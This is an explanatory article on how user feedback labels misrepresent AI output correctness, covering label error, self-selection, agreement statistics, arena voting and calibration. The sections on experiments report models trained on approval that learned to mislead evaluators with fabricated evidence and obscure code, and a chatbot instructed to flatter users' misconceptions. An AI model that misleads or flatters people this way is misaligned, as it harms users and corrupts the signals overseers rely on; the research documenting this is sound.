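# User feedback as a measure of whether AI outputs are right: what appropriateness labels record, and who gives them

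## What a user's label can and cannot be evidence of

User feedback on artificial intelligence is what users tell an AI system's operator about its outputs, such as a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, a score out of five or a written complaint. Operators use it to find faults, compare versions of a product and train new models. Some also treat it as a measure of whether the answers were right. Microsoft's *Pattern 15A* (2021), a page of advice for teams that design AI products, suggests using feedback as a metric of performance, for example to evaluate "output correctness, utility". Correctness and utility are different, and a user may not be able to tell them apart when giving feedback. A traveller may rate an answer about visa rules as useful and only learn that it was wrong on the day of the flight.

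User labels can misrepresent whether outputs are correct for two separate reasons. An output is correct here if it meets a standard independent of the user's opinion, such as a laboratory result, a statute or a program's tests. First, a user may approve a wrong answer or reject a right one. This *label error* would remain even if every user gave feedback. Second, users choose whether to give feedback, and because of this *self-selection* those who respond are not a random sample of those who could have. The *silent users*, who receive an output but give no feedback on it, are usually the great majority. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which 38,992, just under 4%, contained any feedback.

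### Output governance and the three labels

*Output governance* means the rules or systems for deciding whether to release an output as it is, hedge it (attach a warning that it may be wrong), withhold it or send it to a person. For example, the content moderation pipeline in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) gives each post one of three outcomes: allow, flag or review. It processes the same content twice, once in plain English and once in a version that mixes languages, and sends the post to a human reviewer if the results differ.

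Some schemes for institutions are more elaborate. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) has four tiers (auto, spot-check, gate and hold), and the system may move a case up the tiers but never down. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a language model scores each output for risk and for agreement with policy and with the evidence. A medium or low score on either kind of agreement prompts the expert using the system to review the output.

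Someone has to set the thresholds in such schemes, and users' opinions are the easiest data to collect on whether they are set correctly. An *appropriateness label* is a person's judgement that an output was appropriate, too cautious or too confident. "Too confident" is a reason for the operator to hedge or withhold similar outputs in future, "too cautious" is a reason to drop the hedge or answer the question that the system declined, and "appropriate" is a reason to leave the rule alone. The two complaints do not have equal standing in every design. The tiers in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* only move upward, so the system can act on a worry about overconfidence by escalating the current case, whereas a complaint about caution can only lead someone to change the triggers for later cases.

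Acting on a mistaken label can do harm, because hedges change what people do. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which hedges appeared on exactly the turns where the system was wrong. Users' acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns hardly moved (79% to 74%, not a statistically significant change). In another condition, the system placed hedges according to its own uncertainty, and 69% of them were on real errors. When it hedged a correct turn, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. The paper found no statistically significant difference in that condition, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it suggests that operators who add hedges because users called correct answers too confident could lead people to reject those answers.

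A thumbs-down button is also a poor instrument for output governance, because it merges "too cautious" with "too confident", and the operator would have to do opposite things about them. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, a chapter of Google's guidebook for designers of AI products, advises that the options in a feedback form should exclude one another and together cover everything a user might usefully want to report. It offers thumbs-up and thumbs-down as a pair that meets this test, which may be true for tuning recommendations but isn't for output governance. Even the three labels can overlap. A reply about a medicine may be too confident about the dose and too cautious about whether the patient needs to see a doctor, and a user who has to pick one label for the whole reply will leave out one of those problems.

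### What one click may record

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant whether she may sublet a room. The assistant has her lease, which permits it, but doesn't have an amendment she signed a year later.

Whether she may sublet is a question of correctness, and the answer depends on the amendment. Whether the reply was *appropriate* depends on the evidence available. "The lease allows it, but check for later amendments" is an appropriate reply even if the amendment forbids subletting, while a flat "yes" is too confident even if the amendment turns out to be about parking. Her satisfaction is a third matter. She wanted to hear yes, and the reply came quickly and in a pleasant tone. If the product had shown her two replies and asked which was better, her choice would have recorded a preference, which is only comparative, so one reply would have been chosen even if both were wrong.

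Appropriateness labels are meant to record how well a reply fits the evidence, but the user often can't see the evidence. The tenant doesn't know which documents the assistant had read. She can judge by the reply's tone or by how things turned out, but neither is reliable. A lucky guess, for example, will look appropriate in hindsight. A single label also can't show whether the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, because that property, *calibration*, exists only over a set of answers.

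*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne 2026) distinguishes three roles that paid annotators may have in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply independent evidence. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to settle how the system should behave. Evidence about a matter of fact requires annotators with some knowledge of the subject, while evidence about a community's beliefs or preferences requires a representative group but no expertise. On Coyne's account, asking people only which output they prefer need not be a request for evidence.

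A user's label can be wrong only if there is a standard to judge it against. A user who says "I liked it" is hardly ever mistaken. An error arises when the operator takes "I liked it" to mean "it was right", and that error is as much the operator's as the user's.

What a label is evidence of depends largely on how the question is worded. "Given what you know, is this output true?" directs a person to the facts, while "Would most people find this offensive?" directs them to the community's views. Coyne criticises OpenAI's instructions to the labellers of InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, for telling them to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless without saying by whose standards. Labellers might have applied company policy, their own views or a guess at public opinion, and the data would have mixed these together. A thumb icon comes with even less instruction.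 Google PAIR notes that one favourable rating can mean anything from mild acceptance to a wish to see nothing else, and advises designers to give such signals less weight in tuning.

A user who sincerely means to report whether an answer is correct may not have checked it. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about how they use conversational systems. One looked only at the high-level structure of an answer and called this "more of a gut check", and another, when short of time, copied and pasted the output without thinking about feedback. There are too few interviews to establish how common this is, but they suggest how a user acting in good faith could give a thumbs-up to a fluent wrong answer.

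### How operators collect labels

Systems usually collect feedback through a button that the user may press. Microsoft recommends this method for separate outputs that people can rate one at a time, using a yes-or-no rating, a scale, a short questionnaire or a text box. Most of the pitfalls Microsoft lists concern clarity. Users may not notice that they can respond, may not understand the options, or may not know which item they are rating. All five of the inexperienced users whom Sharma and colleagues interviewed either had not known that they could give feedback or remarked that the system had never prompted them for it.

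Microsoft's *Pattern 15B* (2021) describes the alternative of having the system ask selected users about selected outputs. Microsoft recommends this where a permanent button would be impractical or dangerous, as in a car, or where the team wants to hear from a particular group. The team can ask everyone or rotate the request among groups of users. This helps measurement because the operator knows whom it asked and how many declined. Users can still easily decline, though, and Microsoft warns that the sampling strategy may introduce bias. For example, a product that asks only after long conversations will hear only from users who have them.

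Both Microsoft pages caution that feedback can suffer from *reporting bias* because users with moderate views may not respond, and they advise teams that find this in their data to bring in other sources. The same pages suggest using feedback as a metric of correctness, and a team that does so has to follow this advice too.

Expert review produces a different kind of label. Under the scheme in *Toward AI epidemiology*, an expert confirms that an output is appropriately grounded for its intended use before it leaves the system. Experts have knowledge that most users lack, and they can apply a written standard. But this expert is also the user, who may have prompted the system again until the scores improved, and so is confirming work that is partly their own. In schemes that send only doubtful outputs to a reviewer, the reviewer's labels cover only those outputs.

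Operators can also infer users' opinions from their behaviour, such as whether they accept or dismiss a suggestion. Google PAIR calls this implicit feedback, to distinguish it from the explicit feedback that users give on purpose. Implicit feedback covers users who never give the explicit kind, but it can be hard to interpret. One person told Sharma and colleagues that they had accepted a sub-optimal reply and fixed it by hand because that was faster than prompting again. This would appear in a log as an acceptance.

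### Label error, with a verdict on every answer

Survey researchers have long distinguished measurement error (the answers are off) from representation error (the wrong mix of people answered). *balance* (2023), a paper on software for correcting biased samples, describes this distinction as part of the Total Survey Error framework. Self-selection is a form of representation error. Both errors also occur in medical surveys. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, use an HIV survey of 244 pregnant participants in which 19 refused the rapid test and the test sometimes gave the wrong result. They correct for the refusals and the wrong results in separate steps.

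In an invented example, an assistant gives 10,000 answers, and 80% of them are correct. The example assumes for now that every user labels the answer "good" or "bad", where "bad" covers both too cautious and too confident. Users label 95% of the correct answers good, and also 60% of the wrong ones.

Epidemiologists have names for these rates. *Sensitivity* is the probability that a test comes out positive when the condition is present, and *specificity* the probability that it comes out negative when the condition is absent. Treat the user as the test and correctness as the condition. Sensitivity, $Se$, is then 0.95. Specificity, $Sp$, is the share of wrong answers that users judge bad, 0.40. With $p$ for the share of answers that are correct, the share $J$ that users judge good is

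$$J = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p) = 0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.60 \times 0.20 = 0.88.$$

Out of 10,000 answers, users approve 7,600 correct ones and 1,200 wrong ones. The approval rate is therefore 88%, although only 80% of the answers are correct. This gap exists even when every answer gets a label.

An operator looking at a single label wants the reverse probability: given this verdict, how likely is it that the answer was correct? *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formulas. For a "good" verdict,

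$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{good}) = \frac{Se \cdot p}{J} = \frac{0.76}{0.88} \approx 0.86,$$

and for a "bad" one,

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{bad}) = \frac{Sp\,(1-p)}{1-J} = \frac{0.08}{0.12} \approx 0.67.$$

So a "good" verdict raises the chance that an answer is correct only from 80% to 86%. A "bad" verdict is much stronger evidence, raising the chance of an error from 20% to 67%, but one in three "bad" verdicts is still about a correct answer.

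Researchers often check labels by measuring *inter-rater agreement*, the extent to which two people who judge the same items reach the same verdict. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people who both say "good" nearly all the time will agree often whatever they are looking at. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance if each rater kept to his or her own rate of favourable verdicts. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The same formula can compare users' verdicts with the truth. In the example they match on 7,600 correct and 800 wrong answers, so $p_o = 0.84$. Chance alone would give $p_e = 0.80 \times 0.88 + 0.20 \times 0.12 = 0.728$, and kappa comes out at $0.112 / 0.272 \approx 0.41$.

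Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe two obstetricians who classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. The obstetricians agree on 85%, almost the same figure as here, yet their kappa is 0.69. They had a fairly even mix of cases, whereas the assistant's answers are mostly correct, so much of the agreement about them could arise by chance. Vanbelle and colleagues note that kappa can be close to zero at 85% agreement when nearly all the cases are alike, and they recommend looking at agreement on each verdict separately. For the assistant's answers, their measure gives about 0.90 for "good" and only 0.50 for "bad".

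High agreement between users would not rescue the labels either. Imagine that the same 1,200 wrong answers fool everybody and the same 400 correct ones put everybody off. Any two users would then agree on all 10,000 answers, kappa between them would be 1, and the count would still say 88%. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give a way to think about this. They write the label that person $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ as the true value plus three sources of error:

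$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}.$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the truth about the item, and $\beta_j$ is the error that comes from the item itself, which may be ambiguous or hard. $\rho_i$ is the error that comes from the person, since someone without medical knowledge may call a true claim about vitamin D false every time. $\sigma_{ijt}$ is the error that comes from the occasion, such as when the person is tired. Collecting more labels on the same item averages out $\sigma_{ijt}$ and, if the labelers are varied enough, some of $\rho_i$, but it doesn't correct the error when an item misleads everyone.

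Chew and colleagues also allow for tasks, such as judging offensive language, where the true value depends on the person. Satisfaction is similar, since two users who disagree about whether they liked a reply may both be reporting accurately. Coyne therefore considers agreement statistics suitable for questions of fact but not for preferences.

### Self-selection, with 148 labels

Now let users do as they please. Of those who judge their answer good, 1% press the button. Of those who judge it bad, 5% do. The operator receives 88 favourable labels (1% of 8,800) and 60 unfavourable ones (5% of 1,200), 148 in all. The *positive share*, the percentage of the labels received that are favourable, is

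$$S = \frac{J\,r_g}{J\,r_g + (1-J)\,r_b} = \frac{0.88 \times 0.01}{0.88 \times 0.01 + 0.12 \times 0.05} = \frac{88}{148} \approx 59\%,$$

with $r_g$ and $r_b$ for the response rates of people who judge "good" and "bad". Label error had pushed the figure up from 80% to 88%. Self-selection has pulled it down to 59%.

Statisticians call such feedback *missing not at random*, because whether a label is missing depends on what it would have been. *Investigating the missing data mechanism in quality of life outcomes* has an example from medicine. A questionnaire lost in the post is missing for a reason unrelated to the patient's health. But if severely ill patients are too weak to complete theirs, an average over the returned forms will make the patients look healthier than they are. In an intermediate case, business customers respond more often than private ones, but within each group response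 is unrelated to opinion. The operator can then reweight the groups to recover the right average opinion. When data are missing not at random, the observed responses alone are not enough to correct the average. As *Two-stage maximum likelihood approach for item-level missing data in regression* explains, the analyst has to model explicitly why responses are missing, case by case.

The operator sees 10,000 answers, 88 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down. Users would have left the same 148 labels if they had judged only half the answers good, and 1.76% of satisfied users and 1.2% of dissatisfied users had responded. The data therefore give the operator no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

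If users' labeling habits stayed the same, a larger product would narrow the margin of sampling error but leave the figure at 59%. The margin is about 8 percentage points either way with 148 labels, and it would be less than 1 point with the 14,800 labels that a million answers would bring.

Correcting one error also leaves the other in place. Suppose the operator hires experts to establish whether the 148 labeled answers are correct. If whether users respond depends only on their verdict, 76 of the 88 approved answers are correct and so are 20 of the 60 rejected ones, for a total of 96 out of 148, or 65%. Even if the experts make no mistakes, that figure is 15 points too low, because dissatisfied users were more likely to leave a label. Persuading every user to respond would instead bring back the 88% figure, which is 8 points too high. Statistical corrections exist for both errors, but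 each needs information that the labels do not contain.

### When the two errors cancel

Since the errors in this example push in opposite directions, some ratio of response rates must make them cancel. Call the ratio $k = r_b / r_g$. Dividing favourable by unfavourable labels gives

$$\frac{S}{1-S} = \frac{1}{k} \cdot \frac{J}{1-J},$$

and the positive share equals the true share of correct answers when

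$$k = \frac{J/(1-J)}{p/(1-p)} = \frac{0.88/0.12}{0.80/0.20} = \frac{7.33}{4} \approx 1.83.$$

If 1% of contented users and 1.83% of discontented users respond, the operator receives 88 favourable and 22 unfavourable labels, so exactly 80% are favourable. About 19 of the 110 labels are wrong, since 12 are approvals of wrong answers and about 7 are rejections of correct ones. The favourable share would nonetheless match an independent audit exactly, and an operator who compared the two might conclude that users' labels are trustworthy.

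The match also disappears as soon as anything changes. The table changes one thing at a time from the starting case. In one row, the share of correct answers rises from 80% to 90%. In the other, accuracy is unchanged but the wrong answers are more convincing, so users approve 80% of them instead of 60%.

| | Correct answers | Users judge good (full count) | Positive share at 5 to 1 | Positive share at 1.83 to 1 |
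|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80% | 88% | 59% | 80% |
| More answers are correct | 90% | 91.5% | 68% | 85% |
| Wrong answers are more convincing | 80% | 92% | 70% | 86% |

At the ratio that looked perfect, a real 10-point improvement in accuracy raises the positive share by 5 points, while making errors more convincing raises it by 6 without improving accuracy. More convincing errors also produce the larger gain at 5 to 1 and in the full count. An operator choosing between the two changes by positive share alone would therefore choose the one that makes errors more convincing.

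## Experiments that compare users' approval with the right answer

Researchers who know the right answers can test whether training a model on approval makes its errors more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found on two tasks that people approved a larger share of the model's wrong answers after it was trained this way than before.

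### Approval before and after training

In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) and a question with two possible answers. It chose one and argued for it. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage but hardly had time to read all of it.

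In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write test cases and run the program. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem. In both tasks, the evaluators stated how confident they were that the output was correct, and Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, for example $3 instead of $1.50 in the reading task.

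The evaluators judged outputs from each model before and after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to raise a score called the *reward signal*. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two signals. One imitated earlier evaluators who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other imitated the votes of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to imitate, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had typically written two or three simple tests and judged the program by the results. Passing the two easiest tests correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between the evaluators themselves.

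| Task and reward signal | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Mistaken verdicts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier evaluators | 6.0 points | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The rates for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so both figures in each row concern the same questions. In the top row, more than half of the evaluators' verdicts were wrong after training, which is worse than chance.

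The share of wrong answers that people approve is $1 - Sp$ in the notation of the previous section. The invented assistant in that section answers correctly 80% of the time, and its users approve 95% of the correct answers. If it had the rates from the Chatbot Arena row, its approval rate would rise from 85% to 90% with no gain in accuracy, and the chance that an approved answer was correct would fall from 89% to 84%.

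Wen and colleagues found that between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible people could not account for the result. The evaluators did not reduce their effort either. They used the full three minutes in the reading task both before and after the training, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models did become more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the fault lay in the reward signals rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

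Their explanation is that people under time pressure rely on shortcuts, and a signal that imitates those people's verdicts reproduces the shortcuts. Training then favours outputs that satisfy the shortcuts without being right. In the reading task, the model made up evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical, or the argument began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and their fallacies were subtler. In one case the model invented statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

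The trained model's programs had fewer of the obvious faults that evaluators looked for first. They were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

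Both models had only 7 billion parameters, and the programming result depends on a stand-in for human approval. The evaluators might also have done better with more time. But Wen and colleagues selected people with relevant experience and paid them to be accurate, while users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in passing are neither selected for experience nor paid for accuracy.

### Assertive wording

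Tone can mislead people even when nobody has trained a model to please them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some outputs cautious and others authoritative. Crowdworkers marked each output for errors such as false statements and inconsistency with the request. The researchers also annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true rates.

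The crowdworkers underestimated both kinds of error, most of all in assertive outputs. They reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims that could be false. An operator who made answers more cautious and then asked users about accuracy could conclude that accuracy had dropped when it had risen. However, the researchers were testing their own hypothesis, and they concede that their annotations are not strictly unbiased.

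Hosking and colleagues also asked a separate group to score outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and estimated how much each type of error lowered the score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller effects. This may be partly because other crowdworkers had marked the errors and missed many of the factual ones, which would make factual errors seem to affect the scores less than they did. Even so, an operator can't treat such a score as a measure of truth.

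Asking specific questions instead of for a single score may not solve this. When annotators saw an answer that the same model had written for a different request, they marked it down for factual accuracy as well as relevance, although their instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people first form an impression of the whole answer and then find errors to match it. A user who dislikes an answer for some other reason may therefore sincerely call it inaccurate.

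### Novices with a sycophantic assistant

This problem persists in newer models. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of this tendency. The researchers asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two programs. Each program trained a model to sort cases into two classes and contained four planted mistakes.

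Every participant used two chatbots, one per program, both built on GPT-4.1. A hidden step inferred the user's misconceptions from the conversation and passed them to the chatbot. One chatbot had instructions to go along with these misconceptions, while the other did not and tended to correct them. Participants wrote down their theories of what was wrong before they began, then had 10 to 15 minutes with the chatbot.

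Bo and colleagues tested the repaired programs on data that the participants had not seen, using the F1 score, which combines the share of relevant cases a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are right. On average, participants closed 49% of the gap between the faulty program's score and the score with every planted mistake fixed when they used the corrective chatbot, and 5% when they used the sycophantic one. Individual results varied widely, but the difference was statistically significant. Participants also spent more of their time acting on bad advice with the sycophantic chatbot.

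Participants' ratings of the two chatbots did not differ significantly for helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment. When interviewers asked whether the chatbots had differed, 12 of the 24 participants had noticed no difference, and another 5 mentioned something unrelated to sycophancy, such as formatting. Some had noticed a difference but attributed it to themselves. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked uninformed questions. A user who reasons this way may give a thumbs-up to an assistant that misled them.

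With only 24 people, the study could have missed modest differences in the ratings. It also made sycophancy easy to trigger by encouraging novices to put their theories to a chatbot told to endorse them, so it does not measure how often ordinary assistants mislead people in this way. It does show that users' ratings can stay much the same while the quality of the help changes greatly.

### How an arena collects votes

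Chatbot Arena, whose votes supplied one of Wen and colleagues' reward signals, gathers human judgements on a much larger scale. It had over 3 million votes by 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues describe how a visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a brand's reputation can't sway it. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons because it would be hard to get so many different people to apply one grading scale consistently.

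The site turns the votes into ratings with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each chatbot $m$ a score $\xi_m$ such that

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_m - \xi_{m'})}}.$$

If two chatbots have equal scores, voters are equally likely to prefer either one. If one leads by 1, voters will prefer it about 73% of the time. The formula does not include correctness, so a vote for the more plausible of two wrong answers counts as much as a vote for a correct answer.

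Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, ran a version of the site for assistants that search the web and cite the pages they find. Over seven weeks they collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,652 votes, so a large share of conversations ended without a vote, even though the site exists to collect them. They then added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model to see which were associated with winning. Longer answers and answers with more citations won more often.

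To test whether the content of citations affected users' votes, the researchers took about 800 conversations and had a language model split each answer into claims and compare each claim with the page cited for it. An increase of one unit on the study's normalised scale multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.34 for the number of claims with a supporting citation (coefficient 0.29) and 1.31 for the number with an irrelevant one (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, so there is no sign that voters penalised them.

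Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. A thorough answer may contain more citations of every kind and win because it is thorough. Settling this would require showing voters the same answer with good and bad citations. Still, if voters had been checking the links, we would expect a larger gap than the one between 0.29 and 0.27.

### Crowds and experts

Chiang and colleagues report that votes on Chatbot Arena agree well with those of expert raters, and treat this as support for the site's credibility. In a similar comparison by Miroyan and colleagues, three expert annotators judged 100 samples and agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, excluding ties. Random voting would produce 50% agreement, so the kappa formula from the previous section gives $(0.68 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.36$. With at most 100 samples, the 68% has a margin of error of at least 9 points either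 way. The voters were evidently not choosing at random, but an expert would often have chosen the other answer.

When the voter and the expert disagreed, it isn't clear who was wrong. The voter wrote the prompt and may have wanted something that the expert couldn't guess. Miroyan and colleagues say that they don't treat the preferred answer as the correct one. Agreement between users doesn't prove that the winning answers were right, and neither would perfect agreement between voters and experts, unless the experts had checked each answer against a source.

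Agreement may also depend on when the votes were cast. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change in that time. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of the total, and their share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that voters saw often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote. Yet among votes that picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share stayed flat.

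"Both are bad" is the closest thing an arena has to a thumbs-down, because voters judge the answers against their own standard. It made up 19.4% of votes across the whole site in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, so an operator tracking it would have seen almost no progress. Yet the models improved so much over that period that an average model from the end would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from the start. In the terms of the previous section, users' error rates had shifted, so the same verdict meant something different by the end.

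Chen and colleagues can't tell whether voters demanded more or noticed more. If they noticed more, their verdicts may have become more accurate as well as harsher. Nobody can check this from the vote log, which contains no prompts or answers. But the drift was similar across models, so Chen and colleagues could correct for it. When they used verdicts on other unchanged models to estimate how much harsher each month's voters were, the average upward trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An operator could make a similar correction by including a fixed set of old answers among those users rate each month. This would correct for changes over time, but not for errors that users make every month.

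### Why users cannot label what they cannot verify

Sharma and colleagues, whose interviews with users of conversational systems the previous section introduced, identify four *feedback barriers*:

- **Common ground:** the assistant loses track of the goal, and the user gives up or starts a new chat.
- **Verifiability:** the assistant makes claims without reliable evidence, and the user passes them on without checking.
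- **Communication:** the user can't put the fault into words, and the assistant doesn't ask.
- **Informativeness:** the assistant gives too much or too little information, and the user replies with something as thin as "try again".

Lack of common ground, poor communication and uninformative replies mostly explain why feedback is rare or vague, while the difficulty of checking answers can explain why users approve wrong ones. One participant said of a system's research help, "Out of five papers, it makes up one or two". A user would have to look up all five to find out which, and another participant said that checking links and cited papers took more effort. If a user rates the answer without checking it, the rating will reflect how the answer looks.

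This would explain the results with citations, since each additional citation makes an answer look better researched and also gives the user one more page to open. Users can lack knowledge as well as time. The novices in Bo and colleagues' experiment could see the code and the chatbot's advice, but didn't know enough to tell good advice from bad. One of them said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". Participants who knew the field well might have caught the same mistakes immediately.

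Sharma and colleagues built a chat interface to lower the barriers to giving feedback and tried it with 20 people on writing tasks. It lets users comment on particular passages, compare two versions of an answer, and ask the model to explain which instructions and context it used. They report that people gave feedback more often than with ChatGPT, and that the feedback was clearer, more specific and more closely tied to the user's goal. The study doesn't show that people judged facts more accurately. Explanations in particular could make those judgments worse. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, evaluators also saw the model's explanation of why its answer was right, and they approved more wrong answers as that explanation became more coherent. It would help to give users evidence they can check without relying on the model.

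### Tasks on which approval tracks correctness

Approval is most reliable when users can see for themselves that an answer is off the subject, misstates something about their own work, or produces a visibly poor result. It is less reliable, but still somewhat informative, for code that users can run and for simple factual questions. Operators shouldn't take approval as evidence of correctness without a separate check for arguments about long documents, claims that rest on citations the user hasn't opened, or technical advice to beginners.

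Hosking and colleagues report the clearest case of people judging answers correctly. To test attention, they paired an answer to the request with an answer to a different request. Annotators rated the mismatched answer lower more than 97% of the time. The same pool of crowdworkers underestimated factual errors, but their results on the attention test make carelessness a poor explanation. They could tell by reading an answer that it was off topic, but they would have had to look up its facts to know whether they were true.

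Users also know things that no outside expert knows. Someone who asks for a summary of her own career will notice if it lists an employer she never worked for, and one of Sharma and colleagues' participants complained that a system made up things the participant had never mentioned. Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Miroyan and colleagues scored such judgements against a known answer. But when the question is whether a draft says what its author meant, the author's own judgement is the standard, and an expert who disagreed would usually be wrong.

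With code, the reliability of people's approval depends on how thoroughly they test it. Before training, Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved 30% of wrong programs, compared with 41% to 47% of wrong answers in the reading task. The people, time limits and models differed between the tasks, so the ability to run the code may not explain the difference. After training, evaluators approved 48% of wrong programs. Running a program shows only that it works on the inputs someone tried, and the evaluators typically tried a few simple ones. Approval from a developer who first runs a full test suite is much more reliable, because it is based mostly on the tests.

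Participants in Bo and colleagues' study could see measures of their program's performance as they worked. They rated the two chatbots as equally helpful but reported more improvement in the program after using the corrective one. The evidence is weak ($p = 0.04$, on one of eight survey questions), but it suggests that operators may learn more by asking users whether the assistant fixed the problem than whether it was helpful.

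On factual questions, voters seem to favour the better-informed system. Miroyan and colleagues compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on the general-purpose site, and hid the citations so that voters couldn't reward them. Across all 544 comparisons, voters showed no significant preference (143 votes for search, 156 against and 245 ties), but they significantly preferred the search version on questions that asked for a fact. The link between length and winning was also only about half as strong on these questions as it was overall. Miroyan and colleagues did not check the answers against a key, and they note that the search version tended to supply precise dates, names and figures. Voters might have preferred these details because they were correct or simply because they were precise.

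## The label "too confident" and the calibration of answers

The label "too confident" means that the system claimed more certainty than it should have, not just that its answer was wrong. The outcome of one answer can rarely establish this. An assistant should be wrong three times in ten when it says it is 70% sure, so a single wrong answer doesn't prove that 70% was too high.

### One hundred answers at 70%

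Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, states 70% confidence in each, and gets 70 right. Its calibration on this set is perfect. If users learn which answers were right before labeling them, those who received the 30 wrong answers may well call them too confident, because 70% is high confidence for a false answer. Many who received the 70 right answers may call them too cautious, because the assistant hedged on answers that were correct. If all 30 users with wrong answers complain and 40 users with right answers do, the operator receives 70 complaints about confidence that was perfectly calibrated.

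An operator who sees 40 complaints about caution and 30 about overconfidence may follow the majority and raise the stated figure to 80%. The assistant would still be right 70% of the time, so it would now be overconfident. If only 10 of the users with right answers had complained about the hedge, complaints about overconfidence would have outnumbered those about caution by 30 to 10, and the operator might have lowered the figure to 50%. The assistant's accuracy and initial stated confidence are the same in both cases, so the direction of the change depends only on how readily users complain. Lowering the figure doesn't correct any wrong answers, so some users will keep complaining about errors, and the operator may lower it again.

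The operator could instead hedge or withhold future answers that resemble the 30 wrong ones. This works if the errors have something in common. If they don't, about 70% of the answers hedged or withheld will be right.

If a user applies the label "too confident" after learning the outcome, it may mean little more than "wrong". The operator can treat the label as an error report, but needs other information to judge whether the stated confidence was too high.

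### Scoring a set of answers

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far stated confidence is from the share of answers that are right. The analyst sorts the answers into $M$ bands by stated confidence, finds the gap within each band and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

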